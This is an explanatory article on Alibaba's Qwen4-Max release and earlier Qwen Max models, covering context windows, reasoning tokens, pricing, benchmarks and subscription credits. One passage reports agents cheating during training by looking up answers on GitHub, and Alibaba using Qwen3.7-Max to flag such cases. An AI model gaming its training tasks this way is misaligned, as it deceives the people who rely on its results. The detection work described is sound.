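# Qwen4-Max: Alibaba's November 2026 flagship model and its million-token context

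## What Alibaba released, and the terms needed to follow it

Qwen4-Max is a large language model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Alibaba opened a preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window*, 2026) and made the full model generally available on 16 November (TechNode, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*, 2026). The preview ended on 25 November. The model accepts text, images and video, up to about a million tokens at a time, and Alibaba intends it for programming, office work and long, multi-step tasks.

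The preview and the release are separate versions. Developers used the model ID Qwen4-Max-Preview for the first and use Qwen4-Max for the second. *阿里预告Qwen4即将发布* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains that previews on Alibaba's platform are for trying out new abilities and gathering feedback. Alibaba may keep changing a preview, unlike the stable version it offers for commercial use, so a test of the preview does not automatically hold for the release. Kowalski (2026), in *Alibaba retires Qwen4-Max-Preview and switches the old ID to standard pricing*, reported on 27 November that the old name still worked for billing purposes, at the standard Qwen4-Max rate. Sources differ on the release date. TrustList's *Qwen4-Max*, an entry in a software directory, gives 15 November, probably because it was still the evening of the 15th in America when the news came out in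 Beijing.

### Who makes Qwen

Qwen is a series of language and multimodal models developed by Alibaba's Qwen Team. Alibaba Cloud, the company's cloud-computing arm, sells access to them. Its *Model list* of February 2026 had Max at the top for complex tasks, Plus for a balance of quality, speed and cost, Flash for simple jobs, and Coder for programming. A million input tokens cost at least $1.20 on Max and $0.05 on Flash.

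Max also differed from the other models in that list in its context window, which was 262,144 tokens, while the three cheaper grades already had a million. The million-token window in the November headlines was therefore not new for the Qwen family, and not entirely new for Max, since the earlier Qwen3.7-Max-Preview had one too.

### Tokens, the context window and the maximum output

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. Before text reaches the model, a program splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer words are split into two or three. "The cat sat on the mat." is about seven tokens, six for the words and one for the full stop. The model generates its reply one token at a time, using the tokens so far as context for the next, as Qwen's documentation explains.

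By the usual rule of thumb of three-quarters of an English word per token, a million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 1,500 pages at 500 words a page. Code runs very roughly to ten tokens a line, so a million tokens is about 100,000 lines. Video is harder to estimate because the software samples still frames and turns each one into tokens. At 250 tokens a frame, a million tokens would hold about 67 minutes of video sampled at one frame a second, or half that at two frames a second. None of these conversions comes from Alibaba, and real files can differ widely from them.

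The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once. The maximum output is the most it may generate in one reply, and it is usually far smaller. Alibaba Cloud's limits for Qwen3.7-Max-Preview show how the two fit together:

| Limit for Qwen3.7-Max-Preview | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Context window | 1,000,000 |
| Maximum input, reasoning off | 991,808 |
| Maximum input, reasoning on | 983,616 |
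| Maximum output | 131,072 |

The million-token window holds both the input and the reply. The largest input and the largest output add up to more than 1.1 million tokens, so no single request can have both. Someone who loads 950,000 tokens of contracts has at most 50,000 left for the answer. Qwen4-Max-Preview kept the million-token window and tripled the output limit to 393,216 tokens.

Both numbers measure only how much fits. No specification sheet can show whether a model makes good use of a clause on page 900.

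### Reasoning tokens

Many recent models work through a problem in text before they answer, trying an approach, checking it, and perhaps starting again. The tokens in this text are called reasoning tokens. Alibaba's documentation calls the process "thinking", and the sample code from Qianwen AI, the documentation site for Alibaba's model platform, handles it in two phases, first the reasoning and then the answer. According to Qwen's documentation, special markers separate the two in the Qwen3 models, so an application can hide the reasoning and show only the answer.

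TrustList reports that reasoning is on by default in Qwen4-Max. A developer who leaves the default setting unchanged gets the reasoning as well as the answer and pays for both. The price per token is the same with reasoning on or off ($1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens outside China), but a request costs more with reasoning on because it uses more tokens.

Cloudflare, an American internet company that offers Alibaba's models on its platform, publishes the token counts for a short programming question and the reply from Qwen3.8-Max, the predecessor of Qwen4-Max. The question took 73 tokens and the reply 154, of which 49 were reasoning. At Qwen4-Max's prices, the exchange would cost about 0.08 cents, and the reasoning would account for a little over a quarter of that.

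Suppose the model generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning on a hard problem before giving a 500-token answer. The reasoning costs 9 cents and the answer about a fifth of a cent. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, the user waits nearly seven minutes before the answer starts. The preview's output limit covered both reasoning and answer, so long reasoning also left less room for the answer.

Developers have some control over how much the model reasons. Qianwen AI documents a "thinking budget" for Qwen's reasoning models, which caps the number of reasoning tokens. When a model reaches the cap, it stops reasoning and answers immediately, using the reasoning it has done so far. Qwen4-Max also has levels of reasoning effort, including High and Xhigh. *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (杨, 2026) compares these levels by how many tokens they use.

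### Multimodal input and agents

Qwen4-Max is multimodal, meaning it handles more than one kind of data. It accepts text, images and video, whereas Qwen3.7-Max-Preview accepted only text. The model converts an image into tokens in the same sequence as the words, so a screenshot and the question about it both take up space in the same context window.

凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max预览版* (2026) reports that, according to Alibaba, the new model focuses more on finishing actual tasks than traditional question and answer does. These tasks include writing complex code, designing web pages, doing office work and operating software. A model that works this way is called an agent. It has access to tools, such as a terminal for typing commands, a browser or a spreadsheet program, and it works in a loop. The model generates a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the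 result to the model as a new message. The model then either requests another tool or reports that the job is finished.

The loop uses up tokens quickly because the model processes the whole history again at each step. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and adds 1,000 tokens at every step, is working with 29,000 tokens at step 20. That is a small fraction of the million-token context, but over the 20 steps the model has processed 390,000 tokens of input. At $1.50 per million, that input costs about 59 cents, before any charge for output.

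Caching reduces this cost. The platform stores the results of processing a piece of text and charges much less when the same text is sent again. TrustList lists the cached price for Qwen4-Max as $0.075 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price, plus a somewhat higher rate for storing the text the first time. With caching, the input in the example would cost about 8 cents. The price of cached input can matter more than the headline price for anyone running agents.

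### Parameters, experts and weights

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture of experts, parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks only a few of them to process each token. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry. They develop their division of labour during training, and it often makes little sense to a human reader.

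A mixture-of-experts model's size is given as total parameters, which are all the numbers it contains, and active parameters, which are those it uses for one token. Qwen's model names often include both. For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Qwen's *Key Concepts* lists as a mixture-of-experts model, has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* that Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, 71 billion of them active, so it uses about 3 per cent of its main network for any one token.

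The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token needs, and therefore much of the model's speed and running cost. The total number determines how much memory the machine needs, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. At one byte per parameter, 2.4 trillion parameters take up 2.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer or a single AI chip can hold in memory.

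A model has open weights when anyone may download its parameters, run it on their own machines, study it and train it further. For the largest models, only a company or laboratory with a rack of expensive hardware can do this. A downloaded copy keeps working even if the developer stops supporting the model. A closed model runs only on the servers of the developer or its partners, so customers depend on the developer to keep it available, unchanged and at a price they can pay. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, as described in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It kept those of Qwen4-Max closed, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

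### Ways to reach the model

Developers use a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. They can pay for each token at a published rate (pay-as-you-go), as in the sums above, or pay a regular subscription fee for a quota of use.

Alibaba's subscription, Token Plan, counts use of all its models against a single quota, 凤凰网 reports, and subscribers can use it in various coding and agent tools. The plan also includes web search and a code interpreter, which lets the model run the programs it writes. QwenCloud's *Token Plan* (2026) lists plans for individuals and teams. The Lite plan covers one or two agents running at once, and in July 2026 the advertised saving over pay-as-you-go was around 40 per cent. Besides Qwen, the subscription includes models from other Chinese developers, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The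 quota makes it harder to work out what one task costs, because subscribers see credits go down rather than a price per token.

The announcements mention several other products, often without explaining them.

| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| Model Studio | Alibaba Cloud's platform for developers, Bailian in Chinese. It provides Qwen and outside models such as DeepSeek and Kimi by API. |
| QwenCloud | The Qwen-branded service through which Alibaba sells API access and Token Plan. |
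| Qwen app | Alibaba's chat assistant for the general public. |
| QwenStudio | A place to try Qwen models directly, without writing code. |
| QwenWork | A subscription product for office work. |
| Qoder | A programming tool in which agents write and edit code. |

Model Studio and QwenCloud overlap, and accounts of the launch differ on which one they name. TechNode reports that Qwen4-Max launched on QwenCloud, TrustList found it in the Model Studio catalogue, and 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, a Chinese news brief, places it on the "Qwen AI platform", the name used inside China. Developers reach the same model through all of them. Switching to it takes little work because Model Studio uses OpenAI's request format. Alibaba Cloud tells customers with existing OpenAI code to change the access key, the web address and the model name.

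When the preview launched on 11 November, people could use it in the Qwen app, QwenStudio, QwenWork and Qoder, but developers needed Token Plan to call it from a program. Pay-as-you-go access came with the general release five days later.

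## Earlier Qwen flagships, September 2025 to September 2026

Alibaba has used the Max name for its top Qwen models since January 2025, and it kept their weights closed until August 2026, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Three releases led up to Qwen4-Max. Qwen3-Max (September 2025) had over a trillion parameters, Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) specialised in long agent tasks, and Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) was about twice the size of Qwen3-Max and accepted images and video. The scores below date from each model's launch and compare it with its rivals at the time.

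### Qwen3-Max and training on a million tokens

Alibaba released Qwen3-Max on 23 September 2025. It had pretrained the model on 36 trillion tokens. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3-Max*, is mostly about efficiency. It reports that Alibaba got 30 per cent more useful computation from its chips than with Qwen2.5-Max and cut the time lost to hardware failures to a fifth of what it had been. Alibaba also used a method called ChunkFlow to train the model on texts of up to a million tokens.

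Long texts are hard to train on because they take a lot of memory. The software runs the model forward over a text to get its predictions, then works backward through the same calculation to find how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and a longer text produces more of them.

Long texts are also rare. In *Efficient Long Context Fine-tuning with Chunk Flow*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a public collection of chatbot conversations. Over 90 per cent had fewer than about 1,000 tokens, while the longest had 303,000. A training run set up for the longest texts wastes most of its capacity on the short ones. Training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on texts of up to 256,000 tokens took 16 chips instead of 4, although only 0.013 per cent of the conversations needed the extra chips. Using 16 chips cut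 training performance on the shorter texts by about 65 per cent.

ChunkFlow arranges texts into chunks of roughly equal size, for example 8,000 tokens, by packing short texts together and splitting long ones. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so each chunk of a long text depends only on earlier chunks, and the software can process them in order. It keeps each chunk's keys and values, the data the model uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones, and discards the other activations. Then it works backward from the last chunk to the first, recalculating the discarded activations as it needs them.

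A text of 256,000 tokens splits into 32 chunks of 8,000. In the setting that uses the least memory, the software stores the activations of one chunk at a time and runs the forward pass twice for the first 31 chunks. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, as Yuan and colleagues assume, this adds about a third to the computing time. It also saves a lot of memory. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took a peak of 59.3 GiB with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 63.8 GiB with texts of up to 256,000. The increase comes from the stored keys and values, which still grow with the text.

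In tests on Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, ChunkFlow was up to 4.53 times as fast as Megatron-LM, a leading training system. The longest texts had 256,000 tokens. For Qwen3-Max, Alibaba Cloud reports a threefold speed gain over context parallelism, which splits a long text across many chips.

As late as April 2026, however, Alibaba Cloud still sold Qwen3-Max with a window of 262,144 tokens, while the cheaper Qwen3.5-Plus had a million. Cost is a plausible reason, because ordinary attention requires the server to hold keys and values for every token in each user's window. The Qwen3.5 generation replaced much of its ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, a type of layer that compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state.

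The version of Qwen3-Max that Alibaba released in September 2025 answered without reasoning first. It scored 69.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, and Qwen3.7-Max scored 80.4 eight months later. A reasoning variant of Qwen3-Max, still in training that September, got full marks on the competition mathematics tests AIME 25 and HMMT. It had a code interpreter and used extra computing power to pursue several lines of reasoning in parallel.

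### Qwen3.7-Max, a text-only model for long jobs

Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May 2026 but did not publish its weights, size or architecture. The model handled only text, while Alibaba's cheaper Plus models handled images.

Qwen3.7-Max brought the million-token window to the Max line's full models. The sample configuration in Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3.7*, sets the window at 1,000,000 tokens and the maximum output at 65,536. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the same limits in round numbers. *Qwen3.7-Max, China's latest top model* reports that the window was four times the previous version's, which fits Qwen3-Max's 262,144 tokens.

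Alibaba's launch scores are little help in judging how well the model used its full context window. Alibaba ran the coding tests with windows of 200,000 or 256,000 tokens. It used texts of up to 128,000 tokens for MRCR v2, a test in which a model has to find one of several very similar passages in a long conversation.

The main change was in training for agent work. Each exercise had three parts: a task, a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) and a verifier that decides whether the model succeeded. Alibaba combined these freely, so the model trained on the same task in different harnesses and with different verifiers. A model that always trains in one harness can learn tricks that work only in that harness.

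As a demonstration, Alibaba had Qwen3.7-Max speed up an attention kernel, a small program that carries out part of a language model's calculations on a chip. The chip, a T-Head design, was not part of the model's training, and the model had no documentation for it. Over about 35 hours, it made 1,158 tool calls and tested its code 432 times. Its final version ran ten times as fast as the standard one. GLM 5.1, the best of the other models Alibaba tried, reached 7.3 times the standard speed, and Qwen3.6-Plus reached 1.1 times. Some rivals stopped early because Alibaba ended a session after five rounds without a tool call, so the test partly measured persistence. The standard version had probably not been tuned for this chip, which would make a large speedup easier to reach. No outside group had repeated the test when DeepLearning.AI covered the launch.

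Alibaba also used Qwen3.7-Max to detect agents cheating during training, for instance by looking up the correct answer on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model reviewed records of training runs, flagged 1,618 cases of cheating and wrote 13 new rules for spotting it. Alibaba Cloud calls the flags accurate but does not say how many were false alarms.

The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model 56.6 on its Intelligence Index, just behind the leading American models and ahead of every other Chinese model. It generated about 97 million tokens during the tests, compared with an average of 35 million. Its hallucination rate of 23 per cent was the lowest of the frontier models tested, partly because it declined to answer more than half of the factual questions.

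### Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model with open weights

Alibaba released a preview of Qwen3.8-Max in mid-July 2026. The full model followed on 3 August, according to both Alibaba (2026) and Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026). American accounts date the release to 2 August, probably because of the time difference.

The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. It builds on the Qwen3.5 architecture from February. Qwen's model card describes 92 layers in groups of four, where three layers use Gated DeltaNet and one uses ordinary attention. In each layer, the router picks ten of 512 experts for each token, and one additional expert always runs. Qwen4-Max kept the total number of parameters but changed much of the design.

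On 12 August Alibaba put the weights online, Qwen's repository shows. For the first time, anyone with enough hardware could run a Max model without Alibaba. They did not get quite the same model, though:

| | Alibaba's hosted version | Downloadable version |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, images and video | Text only |
| Reasoning | Can be switched off | Always on |
| Context window | 1,000,000 tokens by default | 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000 |

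The licence is permissive for small users. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. A business that sells access to the model or to a coding assistant built on it needs a separate licence once the business's annual revenue passes $50 million.

Alibaba's own scores show where the new model improved and where it did not:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
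|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 21.6 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 60.6 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 74.5 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| PaperBench (reproducing research) | 64.8 | 93.0 | 80.3 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| Toolathlon Verified (using tools) | 49.7 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
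| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.4 | 43.6 | 45.7 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| MRCR v2, 256K (finding passages) | 86.7 | 92.9 | 83.2 | – | 93.8 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 65.3 | 66.3 | 69.1 | – | 67.1 |

Qwen3.8-Max improved on its predecessor mainly in agent work. Its DeepSWE score was 35 points higher after less than three months, though still 13.4 points behind Claude Fable 5 and 16.4 behind GPT-5.6 Sol. It was hardly better on knowledge and reasoning questions. This fits Alibaba's work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in simulated workplaces. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Alibaba's internal score rose from 0.474 to 0.725 as the company added more of these environments. The score peaked at around 4,000 environments and then dipped slightly.

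Small differences between the columns mean little because the test conditions varied. On Terminal Bench, Alibaba ran its own model in one harness and took its rivals' best published scores from other harnesses. On DeepSWE, it tried two harnesses and reported the better result. These varied conditions could explain a two-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8, but not a 35-point jump.

The two long-text tests are the most relevant to the million-token window. Qwen3.8-Max improved clearly at finding passages in texts of up to 256,000 tokens, a quarter of its window. On LongBench v2, a test of questions about long documents, it gained one point and outscored only its predecessor among the models compared.

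On visual tasks, Qwen3.8-Max kept up with Claude Fable 5 on an easier test but fell well behind on a harder one. It scored 86.1 on OSWorld-Verified, where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, just above Fable 5's 85.0. On the newer, harder OSWorld 2.0, it fully completed 19.4 per cent of the tasks. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, it scored 46.7, against Fable 5's 66.1.

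Alibaba also says the model can handle videos longer than 100 hours, which is far more than the context window can hold. At one frame a second and 250 tokens a frame, 100 hours comes to 90 million tokens. Qwen's launch post describes a separate memory that organises the people, events and scenes in a video so that the model can look them up.

Outside tests confirmed most of the improvement. On the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 to Qwen3.7-Max's 47 and came fifth overall, behind the open Chinese model Kimi K3 at 60. Qwen3.7-Max had scored 56.6 in May, but Artificial Analysis had since changed the index's tests, so the May score is not comparable with the later ones.

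Alibaba charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for the new model, a fifth less than for Qwen3.7-Max, but the average cost of a task in the index rose from $0.54 to $1.13. If the mix of input and output tokens stayed about the same, the new model used roughly two and a half times as many tokens per task.

### Jobs that ran for days

At the launch, Alibaba mainly presented tasks that Qwen3.8-Max had worked on for hours or days without human help. The company chose and ran all of these tasks itself.

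The longest was a programming project of about 16 days, in which the model built oh-my-cli, a tool for running coding agents from the command line. It turned requests from users into a list of jobs, assigned them to itself, wrote the code, tested it and fixed what failed. By 30 July it had saved 265 sets of changes to the code and opened 127 requests to merge them. These figures measure activity rather than quality, but the whole history is public on GitHub, so other programmers can judge the work.

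In a second test, the model received a research paper on choosing training data and a batch of chips, but no code. It spent about 37 hours reproducing the paper's six main results. It then spent another 88 hours testing 18 ideas of its own, one of which beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a mathematics competition. AIME24 has 30 problems, so this gain is less than one extra problem and is less convincing than the reproduction.

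The model also entered an online competition in which 526 human teams had tried to infer what customers wanted from the customers' chats and screenshots. In 24 hours and 45 submissions, it raised its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.853. This put it ahead of 458 teams, while the other 68 did at least as well. The claim in Alibaba's announcement that it "outperformed human participants" is therefore true of most teams, but not all.

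Another task was to design a small encryption circuit with as few logic gates as possible. The model's first working version had 8,298 gates, and after about 500 rounds of changes it had 678. More than 80 per cent of the reduction came from one early step, in which the model replaced a large division unit with a simpler one that repeatedly shifts and subtracts. The reduction also looks more impressive because it is measured from the model's own inefficient first draft. Still, 678 gates was the best result of any model Alibaba tested, and the design worked after a standard program had laid it out as a physical chip.

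Alibaba had models run online shops for a simulated year. Each model started with 100,000 yuan, and 152 of the nearly 600 suppliers were fraudsters. Qwen3.8-Max finished with 416,252 yuan, 38 per cent more than the runner-up, GLM 5.2, and about two and a half times as much as Qwen3.7-Max.

Some of the office examples are harder to assess. In one, the model marked 1,284 clauses as relevant in hundreds of legal documents within an hour, a job that Alibaba says would take a team of assistants about a week. Qwen's launch post doesn't give the number of clauses marked correctly or the number missed.

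### The September update

A month after the launch, Alibaba released an improved version, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, named for 2 September. Developers can stay on a dated version like this, which Alibaba calls a snapshot, while the main model changes. TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026) describes further training for coding and office work. The context window stayed at a million tokens.

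Alibaba reported that the model's rating on Code Arena had risen 22 points to 1,691, enough for first place. On this leaderboard, people compare web pages made by two models without knowing which model made which, and the site turns their votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a 22-point gain means the new version would beat the old one about 53 per cent of the time. Scores at the top were close, and Claude Opus 5 had led with 1,686 at the August launch.

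### Previews and long windows before Qwen4

By November 2026, Alibaba routinely previewed its Max models before releasing them. It previewed Qwen3-Max in September 2025, and the finished version was better than the preview at programming and using tools, according to Alibaba Cloud's release list. Tongyi Lab's *The Tongyi Weekly* (2025) announced a preview of the reasoning variant that November. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview followed in April 2026, and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* describes the model as "still under active development". It seems never to have had a full release under that name, since Qwen3.7-Max arrived a month later.

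The July preview of Qwen3.8-Max was the closest precedent for Qwen4-Max's November release. Alibaba offered the preview through Token Plan and its own coding tools at a tenth of the standard price, The Decoder reports, and released the full version about two weeks later. The gap between preview and full release was five days for Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba had also offered a million-token window on every full Max release since May 2026. The preview's output limit of 393,216 tokens equals the total Qwen had recommended allowing for Qwen3.8-Max, with up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and 131,072 for the answer.

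## The preview of 11 November 2026

The preview opened at 10:00 Beijing time on Wednesday 11 November. Alibaba announced it in a few lines on its official account, saying what the model was good at and where to try it. It published no test scores or technical description that day. Outsiders pieced the rest together from documentation pages, subscription terms and early users' videos.

### The teaser and the rumours

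The publicity had begun the previous Friday, 6 November, with a poster carrying one line of Chinese and one of English. The Chinese line, 北冥有鱼，其名为＿, means roughly "In the northern sea there is a fish, and its name is ___". It comes from the opening of the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic more than two thousand years old. The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 explained on 凤凰网 that the missing word is Kun (鲲), the name of an enormous fish, which sounds like "Qwen". In the story the Kun turns into a giant bird, which probably accounts for the English line, "The becoming begins". Some developers abroad stayed up reading about Chinese mythology to solve the puzzle, and a Polish developer wrote an explanation for the others.

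Only some of that week's rumours were accurate. 新智元 repeats a prediction that Qwen4 would arrive alongside Claude Fable 5.5, but Anthropic released Fable 5.2 instead.

Other reports in early November described a Qwen4 design with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. If the reports were accurate, they concerned a smaller Qwen4 model, not Qwen4-Max, which has 19 times as many parameters and uses about 12 times as many for each token. Alibaba gave no parameter count for any Qwen4 model on 11 November.

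People who tried Qwen4 before the launch did not always know which size they had, either. One wrote that the result was very good if it came from "Qwen4 27B", meaning a model with 27 billion parameters. Another predicted that a Qwen4 of that size would be the best model anyone could run on a single graphics card. Anything written about "Qwen4" before 11 November may therefore be about a different model from the one Alibaba put on sale.

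### What the preview could take in and produce

On the morning of the launch, 凤凰网 still listed the context window among the details Alibaba had not disclosed. By mid-afternoon in Beijing, TechNode was reporting a million tokens, with a link to QwenCloud's documentation. The main specifications were these:

| Feature | Qwen4-Max-Preview |
|---|---|
| Input | Text, images and video |
| Output | Text |
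| Context window | 1,000,000 tokens |
| Maximum output | 393,216 tokens, reasoning included |
| Reasoning | On by default, with adjustable effort |
| Request formats | OpenAI's and Anthropic's |

The output limit and the default reasoning setting come from Alibaba Cloud's documentation for the preview, as summarised by TrustList. *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price-tracking site ModelIndex.ai, gives the same two token limits for the general release.

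Token Plan gives subscribers a web address that accepts requests written for either OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so people could use the preview in software they already had. 新智元 ran the preview in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and another early user ran Qwen4 in Alibaba's Qwen Code. Both programs rely on tool calling.

Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* of Token Plan's Team Edition lists web search, the code interpreter, a tool that extracts the contents of a web page, and image search by text or by picture. The model can use these tools during a reply without extra set-up by the developer, and their use counts against the subscriber's quota.

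Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates* adds structured output to the list in its 16 November entry for the full model. Structured output means that the reply follows a format the developer has set in advance. For example, a developer building a database of invoices can require a date, a supplier and an amount for each one, and another program can then read the result without interpreting prose.

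### One long request, with numbers

The preview's reasoning and answer share the limit of 393,216 tokens. If the model spends 300,000 tokens reasoning about a large programming problem, 93,216 remain for the answer, enough for about 70,000 words of English or very roughly 9,300 lines of code.

If the model reasons for 390,000 tokens instead, it has 3,216 left, enough for about 320 lines. A program of 2,000 lines would break off partway through, after the developer had waited and paid for all the reasoning. The thinking budget described earlier guards against this, since a cap of 200,000 reasoning tokens leaves at least 193,216 for the answer. Alibaba Cloud says that Token Plan's "auto" option, which picks a model for each request, does not support the cap, but does not say this about the preview.

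Replies of this length take a long time to generate. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Qwen3.7-Max generated about 208 tokens a second. At that speed, the 300,000 tokens of reasoning would take 24 minutes and the full 393,216 tokens about half an hour. At 50 tokens a second, the full reply would take over two hours.

The length of the input matters too, because input and output almost certainly share the million-token window. For Qwen3.7-Max-Preview, Alibaba Cloud capped input at 16,384 tokens below the full window with reasoning on and 8,192 below it with reasoning off. It would have little reason to do that unless the reply had to fit in the same window.

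If the preview worked the same way, a request could have up to 606,784 tokens of input and still use the whole output limit. Each additional input token would leave one fewer for output. With 800,000 tokens of input, only 200,000 would be left, too few for the 300,000 tokens of reasoning in the example, even before the answer. A developer with a very large codebase might do better to leave some of it out.

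Rate limits can also restrict how often anyone can send such requests. For Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba Cloud allows a million tokens a minute in Singapore and Tokyo, so one request that fills the window uses up the minute's allowance. The allowance is five million in Beijing and ten million in Virginia.

### How unusual the limits were

A million-token window was nothing special by November 2026. Google had introduced one with Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and OpenAI followed with GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Output limits grew later and more unevenly:

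| Model | Release | Context window | Maximum output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,047,576 | 32,768 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,048,576 (input) | 65,536 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 400,000 | 128,000 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 65,536 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 1,000,000 | 393,216 (recommended total) |
| Qwen4-Max-Preview | November 2026 | 1,000,000 | 393,216 |

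The preview could write six times as much in one reply as Qwen3.7-Max could at its launch in May, and about three times as much as GPT-5, but there was little change from Qwen3.8-Max. The three American models in the table date from 2025, and their makers had replaced them by the time of the preview. The table shows how far the limits had moved in a year and a half, but it does not compare the preview with Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

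An agent works in many short steps, so it seldom needs hundreds of thousands of tokens in one reply. A high output limit matters more for a single hard problem that takes a lot of reasoning, or for a document or program that the model has to produce in one go.

### Access, credits and discounts

Outside Alibaba's own apps, the preview was available only through Token Plan, which accepted both qwen4-max-preview and qwen4.0-max-preview as the model name. Bills listed the model as qwen4.0-max-preview.

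Alibaba Cloud set the end of the preview in advance for midnight at the close of 25 November in Beijing (11 a.m. in New York). It also stated that "no changes will be made during this period". The wording suggests that this covers the model itself. If so, the preview was more stable than Alibaba's general definition of a preview implies, and a result from the first day should still have held on the last.

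Token Plan counts use in credits. The number of credits a request takes depends on the model, the number of tokens, whether reasoning is on and which tools the model uses. Alibaba Cloud gives an example for an older and cheaper model, Qwen3.6-Plus:

| Part of the request | Tokens | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 8,349 | 1.67 |
| Cached input | 40,794 | 0.82 |
| Output | 573 | 0.69 |

The whole request takes 3.18 credits. The cached input is nearly five times as long as the new input but takes half as many credits, so a long conversation with an agent uses up the quota more slowly than its length would suggest. Output takes the most credits per token, at six times the rate for new input. Because the preview reasons at length, output would account for most of the credits used on a short question.

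The price of a credit depends on the subscription. Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* of the Personal Edition gives prices far below those for teams:

| Plan | Yuan per month | Credits per month | Yuan per 1,000 credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Lite | 39 | 20,000 | 1.95 |
| Personal Essential | 79 | 45,000 | 1.76 |
| Personal Standard | 139 | 80,000 | 1.74 |
| Personal Pro | 312 | 200,000 | 1.56 |
| Team Standard (per seat) | 150 | 25,000 | 6.00 |
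| Team Advanced (per seat) | 550 | 100,000 | 5.50 |
| Team Premium (per seat) | 1,298 | 250,000 | 5.19 |

Personal plans may cost less partly because they give Alibaba data. It uses what personal subscribers type, and what the models write back, to improve its services and models. Subscribers can stop this by cancelling the plan, but Alibaba keeps the right to use what it has already collected. It promises not to train on teams' conversations. A programmer trying the preview on an employer's private code therefore had good reason to pay the team price, which was about three times as high per credit.

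The advertised discount, "from a tenth of the original price", combined two offers. During the preview, requests to the new model used only 20 per cent of the usual credits, and 凤凰网 reports that new customers could get a further half off. The Personal Edition's price list shows that this second offer was a half-price subscription to one of the two cheapest plans, for people who had never had a personal plan. A new Lite subscriber paid 19.5 yuan for 20,000 credits, which covered as many requests to the preview as 100,000 credits would have at the standard rate. Without either offer, those 100,000 credits would have cost 195 yuan.

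Existing subscribers paid a fifth of the usual rate, but *Qwen4-Max预览版已首发上线阿里Token Plan* (2026), a news brief published by 东方财富网 21 minutes after the opening, gave only the lower figure of a tenth. Between 22:00 and 08:00 Beijing time, Team Edition users got another 60 per cent off the one-fifth rate, which brought it down to 8 per cent of the usual rate. A job that normally took 1,000 credits took 200 by day and 80 by night. Those hours are 09:00 to 19:00 in New York, so an American team with a Chinese subscription could have worked at the night rate all day. Alibaba makes callers abroad responsible for checking that they comply with local law.

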